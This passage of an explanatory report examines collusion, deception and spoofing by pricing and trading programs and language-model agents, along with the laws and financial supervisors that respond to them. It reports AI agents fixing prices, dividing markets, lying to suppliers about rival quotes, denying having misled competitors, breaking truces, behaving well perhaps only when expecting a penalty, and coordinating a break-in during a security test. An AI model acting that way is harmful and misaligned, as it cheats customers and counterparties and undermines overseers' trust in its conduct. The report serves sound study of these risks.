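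For the two shops, this is 3.50/7.00, or 0.5. Each will keep the price high if it values a dollar tomorrow at 50 cents or more today. With five shops, each has a smaller share of the collusive profit and more to gain by undercutting, so the threshold rises to 0.81. With ten shops, it is 0.91. Slow detection also makes collusion harder. If a cheating shop's rival takes two days to respond, *δ*² must be at least 0.5, so *δ* must be at least 0.71.

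Programs that change prices every day, or every second, have discount factors very close to 1, so impatience is unlikely to stop them from colluding. They may have more trouble noticing that somebody has cheated, especially in a financial market, where prices also move for other reasons. The condition also covers only whether collusion can last once each side expects retaliation, not whether learning programs will ever come to expect it.

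In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs could collude. Their simulated sellers learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts. But Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them.

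*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated a market with just two sellers, fixed costs and predictable demand. It found that pricing programs using a newer learning method could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, which would take 137 years if the sellers changed their prices once a day but about 14 hours if they changed them every second. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the rest, at least one seller could have gained by cutting its price, so any high prices were less secure.

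### Traders that hold back

Traders can collude by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $10.00 is really worth $11.20. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents, and for simplicity both pay the final price:

| Shares bought | Final price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 400 each | $10.80 | $160 each |
| 300 each | $10.60 | $180 each |
| 300 and 450 | $10.75 | $135 and $202.50 |

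When each trader buys 400 shares, neither can gain by changing its own order, so this is the competitive result. Both earn more if they buy only 300 each, although either could earn still more by buying 450 while the other buys 300. By the condition above, they can keep buying 300 if *δ* is at least 22.50/42.50, or 0.53. The price then stays further from the share's true value, so everyone else learns less from it.

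Dou, Goldstein and Ji found this kind of restraint among simulated traders trained with Q-learning. Fortune (2025) reports that some of their programs behaved like hedge funds and others like ordinary investors, while simulated market makers set the prices. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the informed traders reacted too weakly to what they knew and kept their profits above the competitive level without agreeing to do so or communicating.

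They did so through two mechanisms. One is the threat of punishment, as with the rice shops. It arises only when prices don't reflect information too well and the informed traders' advantage isn't too large. The other is biased learning, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". For example, a program that happens to lose money on a few large trades early on may stop making them, and never find out that they are profitable on average. If all the programs learn the same way, they all trade too cautiously and benefit from one another's caution. This can happen even when prices reflect information well.

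Biased learning raises profits above the competitive level, so it counts as collusion in the sense used here, but it is hard to call it an alliance because no trader holds back on account of what another might do. Researchers can tell the two mechanisms apart by forcing one program to trade aggressively for a while and seeing whether the others retaliate.

It is unclear how well either mechanism would work in a real market. Q-learning is slow, and market conditions could change before the programs had learned to punish one another. Biased learning needs no such coordination, but it depends on the programs making similar mistakes. That is more plausible if many firms use the same few models, a risk that *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* also raises.

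Collusion has also appeared among market makers. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes work by Cont and Xiong in which competing programs learned to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices wider than competition would allow.

### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models can skip the long training. In 2023 and 2024, Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for rival products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit. They didn't suggest colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars, or mention that the competitor was a program.

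In Fish and colleagues' market, two firms that each pay $1.00 to make a product would charge about $1.47 if they competed and about $1.92 if a single owner controlled both. Under the demand formula, each firm earns about $22 a round when both charge the lower price and about $34 when both charge the higher one. A firm could earn about $41 by undercutting a rival that charges $1.92. The threshold for the patience condition is therefore about 0.4, which is easy to meet.

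The researchers ran the agents 21 times under each of two sets of instructions, neither of which would look suspicious to a user. The agents charged more than the competitive price under both. One set repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, and agents given it made combined profits close to what a single owner would have made. The other set mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and agents given it charged substantially lower prices.

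To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched 88,419 sentences from the agents' plans. Of the 239 that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. When the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with one of these sentences, the agent set substantially higher prices. Concern about price wars can therefore raise prices, but it appeared in only about 0.3% of the sentences, so it may not explain most of the effect.

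The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. Fish and colleagues note that this is consistent with punishment. An agent that merely copied its rival's prices would produce much the same pattern, though copying would also make undercutting less profitable.

The results held with GPT-5.2, less predictable demand and different kinds of pricing program. Three hundred rounds is less than a year of daily prices, so learning time is a much smaller obstacle than it was for Q-learning. The market is still simpler than most real ones, because the main experiment has only two firms and high prices don't attract new competitors.

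Language models can also limit competition without raising a shared price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the markets between themselves without being told to.

When agents can talk, they may collude openly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated trading session in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels and set minimum prices. The agents' instructions were to maximise profit and didn't mention collusion. They also included a statement that a separate system handled risk checks, which could have encouraged an agent to treat following the rules as that system's responsibility.

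### Vending machines run by rival models

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models buy stock from suppliers, set prices and can email one another. This is retail rather than financial trading, but the models can attempt several kinds of deception and alliance at once.

Claude Opus 4.6 arranged for the competing machines to charge $3 for bottled water, according to Futurism, and congratulated itself that its "pricing coordination worked". It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better, refusing to raise prices with a rival and saying this was "risky and probably against the rules", according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*.

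The next models did not show the same restraint. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. In a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose price collusion, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 also invented competing quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It once recognised that price fixing could break American competition law, but later returned to similar schemes.

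The models sometimes broke their agreements with one another. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for its GPT competitor and one for the Chinese model Kimi. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in the same contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The counts of broken truces aren't adjusted for how many truces each model made, so they can't show which was the least reliable.

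Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but that doesn't show that its lies or broken truces increased its balance. It may just have managed its stock better. Andon Labs could measure the effect of dishonesty by rerunning the contest with suppliers that check competing quotes, or with no email between the competitors.

In at least some tests, the instructions gave the models part of their motive. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's work, says that the prompt for Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents. Nobody told the models to lie or form cartels, but they were under much more pressure than the agents that Fish and colleagues told to maximise profit.

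Some models also suspected that the business wasn't real. According to Andon Labs, this could make misconduct easier to justify, since no real person would suffer. The suspicion also led Opus 4.8 to consider what punishments the designers might have programmed into the simulation. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended on expecting a penalty, and it might agree to collude in a market where it thought nobody was checking.

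## Real markets: agents in use, the law and financial supervisors

The simulated traders and shopkeepers harmed no real customers, and there are far fewer records from real markets. By December 2026, companies had let AI agents bargain over real goods, and economists had studied pricing programs at real petrol stations. Financial supervisors had also warned about manipulation and collusion by trading agents, mostly as possible risks.

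### Agents that traded real belongings

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade employees' belongings (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend and bargained with the others in a chat channel, without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

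One employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent announced that it had up to $100 for a bike, and another agent offered a folding bike in need of repair for about $75. The buyer replied that it didn't have much and suggested $55, and they settled on $65. This claim was misleading on its face, but it is unlikely to have fooled a seller that had just read the budget, and it fit the persona the employee had requested.

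Another agent, while arranging a free day out with an employee's dog, apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online. The story was false, like Cicero's claim that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, but there is no sign that it won the agent better terms.

Anthropic's account gives no rate of false claims. The company could calculate one by comparing what each agent said about its limit with the minimum price the employee stated in the interview. Even a low rate would be weak evidence about business negotiations, because these agents represented colleagues, one of whom asked to come across as "nice and not a haggler", and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive.

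Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, without exchanging the goods. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold the folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and got $65 after several buyers bid, while Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35.

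The employees didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred Haiku's results. People who can't tell that their agent got a poor price would probably also fail to notice that another agent had misled it.

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices after Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had chosen. In the Risk-like game described earlier, similar advice helped agents win more games and made them more deceptive. Project Deal doesn't show whether aggressive instructions made its agents less honest.

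Companies began automating supplier negotiations before language models became common. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek et al., 2022) describes a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Pactum reached agreements with 64% of the suppliers it approached and saved Walmart an average of 1.5%. Managers had prepared the scenarios and the acceptable trade-offs, so the chatbot had little room to invent tactics. The paper reports results on savings and payment terms but not on honesty.

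### Higher margins at German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence on pricing programs comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs.

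The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to its rivals. Because stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, they predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand was adopting the software. A decision at a brand's headquarters is less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

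Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In a 2020 version of the study, margins in two-station markets did not rise when only one station had adopted the software, but they rose by 28% when both had. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, stations with no competitors should also have benefited, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, which would fit several explanations. The programs may have slowly learned to avoid undercutting each other. They may have simply matched every price cut instantly, which makes undercutting pointless without any learning. Or managers may have needed a year to find settings that worked. The researchers saw prices but not the programs' code or instructions. To separate these explanations, they would need the software's records,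 or a test of how one station's program reacted when its rival cut prices at random.

The study therefore provides good evidence that pricing software can raise real prices, but much weaker evidence that the software learned to collude. It provides no evidence about deception, because drivers could see every price.

### How far agents trade on their own

Programs have placed orders on exchanges for decades, usually by following rules that people wrote, whereas the agent that discovered spoofing in Byrd's simulation found its own strategy. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, wrote in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use. Trading firms mainly used older techniques, such as decision trees, to improve the predictions behind their rules.

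Agents have since become common in finance, but mostly for other tasks. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets, published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The results describe only the firms that took part.

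The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* concludes that, in trading, firms were using more autonomous forms of AI primarily for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. Firms struggle to predict what these systems will do and to keep them within limits when markets change quickly. The Bank expects that firms may rely on agents more directly if agents start to outperform conventional models in tests.

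These sources could miss some trading agents. A firm whose agent has found a profitable strategy has good reason to keep it secret, and the Bank doesn't supervise some trading firms. But if few firms let agents trade freely, the absence of known cases of learned spoofing is only weak evidence that agents wouldn't spoof.

### Who intended to cancel the order?

American law has banned spoofing by name in futures and similar markets since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before execution. Traders often cancel orders for honest reasons, so the definition depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said in 2013 guidance that recklessness isn't enough. In the stock market, prosecutors rely on broader bans on fraud and manipulation, which also generally require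 a culpable state of mind.

A trader who intends to spoof can be convicted even if a program places the orders. In 2015, a jury convicted Michael Coscia, whose programs placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. The programmer who wrote them testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

Byrd's agent, which learned to spoof on its own, would be a much harder case. If a firm used such an agent in good faith, without knowing what it had learned, the firm's managers wouldn't have intended to cancel the orders, and there would be no programmer to testify about decoys.

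Investigators could use the behavioural test introduced at the beginning to help judge whether the agent itself had the intention. They would rerun the agent in a simulated market where other traders ignored the order book. If it stopped placing the large orders, that would be good evidence that it had placed them for their effect on others. But American law punishes people and companies, so a court would still have to decide whose state of mind the result revealed.

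If managers saw that their agent nearly always cancelled its large orders just after trading on the other side, and left it running, they would find it difficult to deny knowing what it did, which would weaken the firm's position. Regulators can also penalise registered firms for failing to supervise their trading, without having to prove that anyone meant to spoof. That may be the more practical charge against a firm that never checked how its agent traded.

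European law is easier to apply to learning agents. Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The regulation expressly covers algorithmic strategies, and its list of warning signs includes orders that change the best displayed price and are withdrawn before anyone can accept them. Britain kept largely the same rules after leaving the EU.

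The firm and individuals who take part in the decision to trade can therefore break the rule without anyone having planned to deceive. In this respect Article 12 resembles Park and colleagues' definition of deception, while the American ban is closer to the rival definition. Intention still matters for the most serious penalties, because the EU directive on criminal sanctions covers intentional conduct.

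A rule based on effects could punish honest traders, since a large order that a trader cancels after bad news can also mislead people. The regulation allows a defence for traders who had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A firm that uses a learning agent might struggle to say what the reasons for an order were.

### High prices without an agreement

Competition law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Both require some kind of coordination between firms. Two shops that watch each other and independently decide not to start a price war have not broken these rules, even though customers pay more.

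The law is clear when people agree on prices first and use software afterwards. In 2015, David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters sold online. He had agreed on prices with other sellers and written code to carry out the agreement.

Suppose two sellers separately buy pricing agents and tell them only to maximise profit, as in Fish and colleagues' simulation. The agents learn that price cuts lead to price wars, and both keep prices high. The sellers never speak to each other, and the agents exchange only prices. This resembles collusion in the economic sense used here, but there may be no agreement to prosecute.

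In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests complained that competing hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had licensed the same pricing software. By the time an American appeals court ruled in August 2025, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. The court held that separate licences with the software company did not in themselves restrain competition. The hotels were free to ignore the recommended prices. A California law that took effect in January 2026 specifically covers pricing algorithms shared by competitors, but it mainly targets using them as part of an unlawful agreement or pressuring others to adopt the recommended prices.

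Collusion may be easier to prove when agents can write to one another. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed the price of bottled water in Andon Labs' simulation, and in a real market its emails would have been evidence of an agreement. Pricing programs that do not communicate leave no such evidence. The agent's owner could argue that it never authorised the deal, but the European Commission rejects that kind of excuse in its 2023 guidelines, which compare an algorithm to an employee who works under the firm's direction or control.

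| Law | What the authority has to show | Difficulty with a learning agent | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel the order | Nobody may have intended it | People who intended it and their firm, or the firm for poor supervision under separate rules |
| EU and British market abuse rules | A false or misleading signal, or a likely one | Legitimate reasons may be hard to establish | The firm and people involved in the decision |
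| US ban on price fixing | An agreement between competitors | Prices may rise without one | Firms and individuals who agreed |
| EU ban on price fixing | An agreement or concerted practice | Prices may rise without contact | The firms |

A company may be liable if its bargaining agent lies to a customer, because the law of misrepresentation protects people who rely on false statements. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had made a mistake rather than bluffed, but the passenger didn't have to prove that anybody meant to deceive him.

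### What supervisors have warned about

The Bank of England's 2025 report covers much the same risks as the simulations. It warns that trading agents might learn that market stress is profitable and try to cause it, and that collusion or manipulation could emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness". The Bank points to existing conduct rules and to a British regime that makes senior managers personally accountable, but acknowledges practical difficulties in establishing who is liable for an AI model's decisions.

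Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, had taken a firmer position in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech given in a personal capacity. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he held that a manager who chooses a complex trading program over a simpler one is responsible for any harm that results from the difference. His view would prevent a manager from using ignorance as an excuse, but American spoofing law would still require proof of intent.

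Hall told members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Four days later, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning about collusion and manipulation, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. No supervisor appears to have publicly documented an agent that taught itself to spoof or collude in a real financial market.

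Much of the concern is about herding, which requires neither deception nor an alliance. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed it in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*. If many firms use agents trained in similar ways on similar data, the agents may all sell at once and turn a small fall into a large one, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). The Bank's committee returned to this risk in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Herding and collusion can have a common cause, since the simulated traders that learned "artificial stupidity" also profited by making similar mistakes. But unlike collusion, in which agents profit by holding back, a rush to sell may lose the agents money.

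The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* says real incidents show how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a cybersecurity test rather than a negotiation, OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation found one another through a message board and coordinated a break-in without being told to. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* reports that the Bank's committee treated such incidents mainly as a reason to prepare for cyber attacks and operational failures.

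### What supervisors have done

So far, supervisors have mostly gathered information. When a committee of British MPs accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach, Breeden (2026) rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, citing the Bank's surveys, meetings with firms and research. The Bank was also developing simulations with foreign partners to learn when trading agents would herd. In one, Project Logos, agents built on language models manage portfolios in an artificial market.

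Breeden added that this work could explore how to include public policy goals in what the agents try to maximise. Byrd's experiment suggests that this will be difficult, because other traders still lost heavily after he penalised suspicious orders. A simulation would have to measure how other traders fare as well as whether an agent appears to follow the rules.

The Bank has also looked at ways to stop agents in an emergency, as Computer Weekly reported in July in *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). European rules already require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their orders at once. A kill switch is suited to a sudden crash, but it would be much less useful against collusion, which can look like an unusually calm market with steady prices and no undercutting.

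British officials differ somewhat in how they talk about new rules. Breeden said in June that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote in September that formal regulation might well be introduced, but that understanding, testing and ways to intervene should come first, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the FCA, told MPs in October that his priority was to make full use of its existing powers.

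In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from its tests with firms, and said that senior managers should be personally responsible for AI systems. According to Legal 500, it also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. If a firm catches its own agent placing orders that it always cancels, the regulator might hear about it even if no other trader complains. But the firm would first have to recognise the pattern, and collusion between agents at two firms might not look like a failure to either firm.
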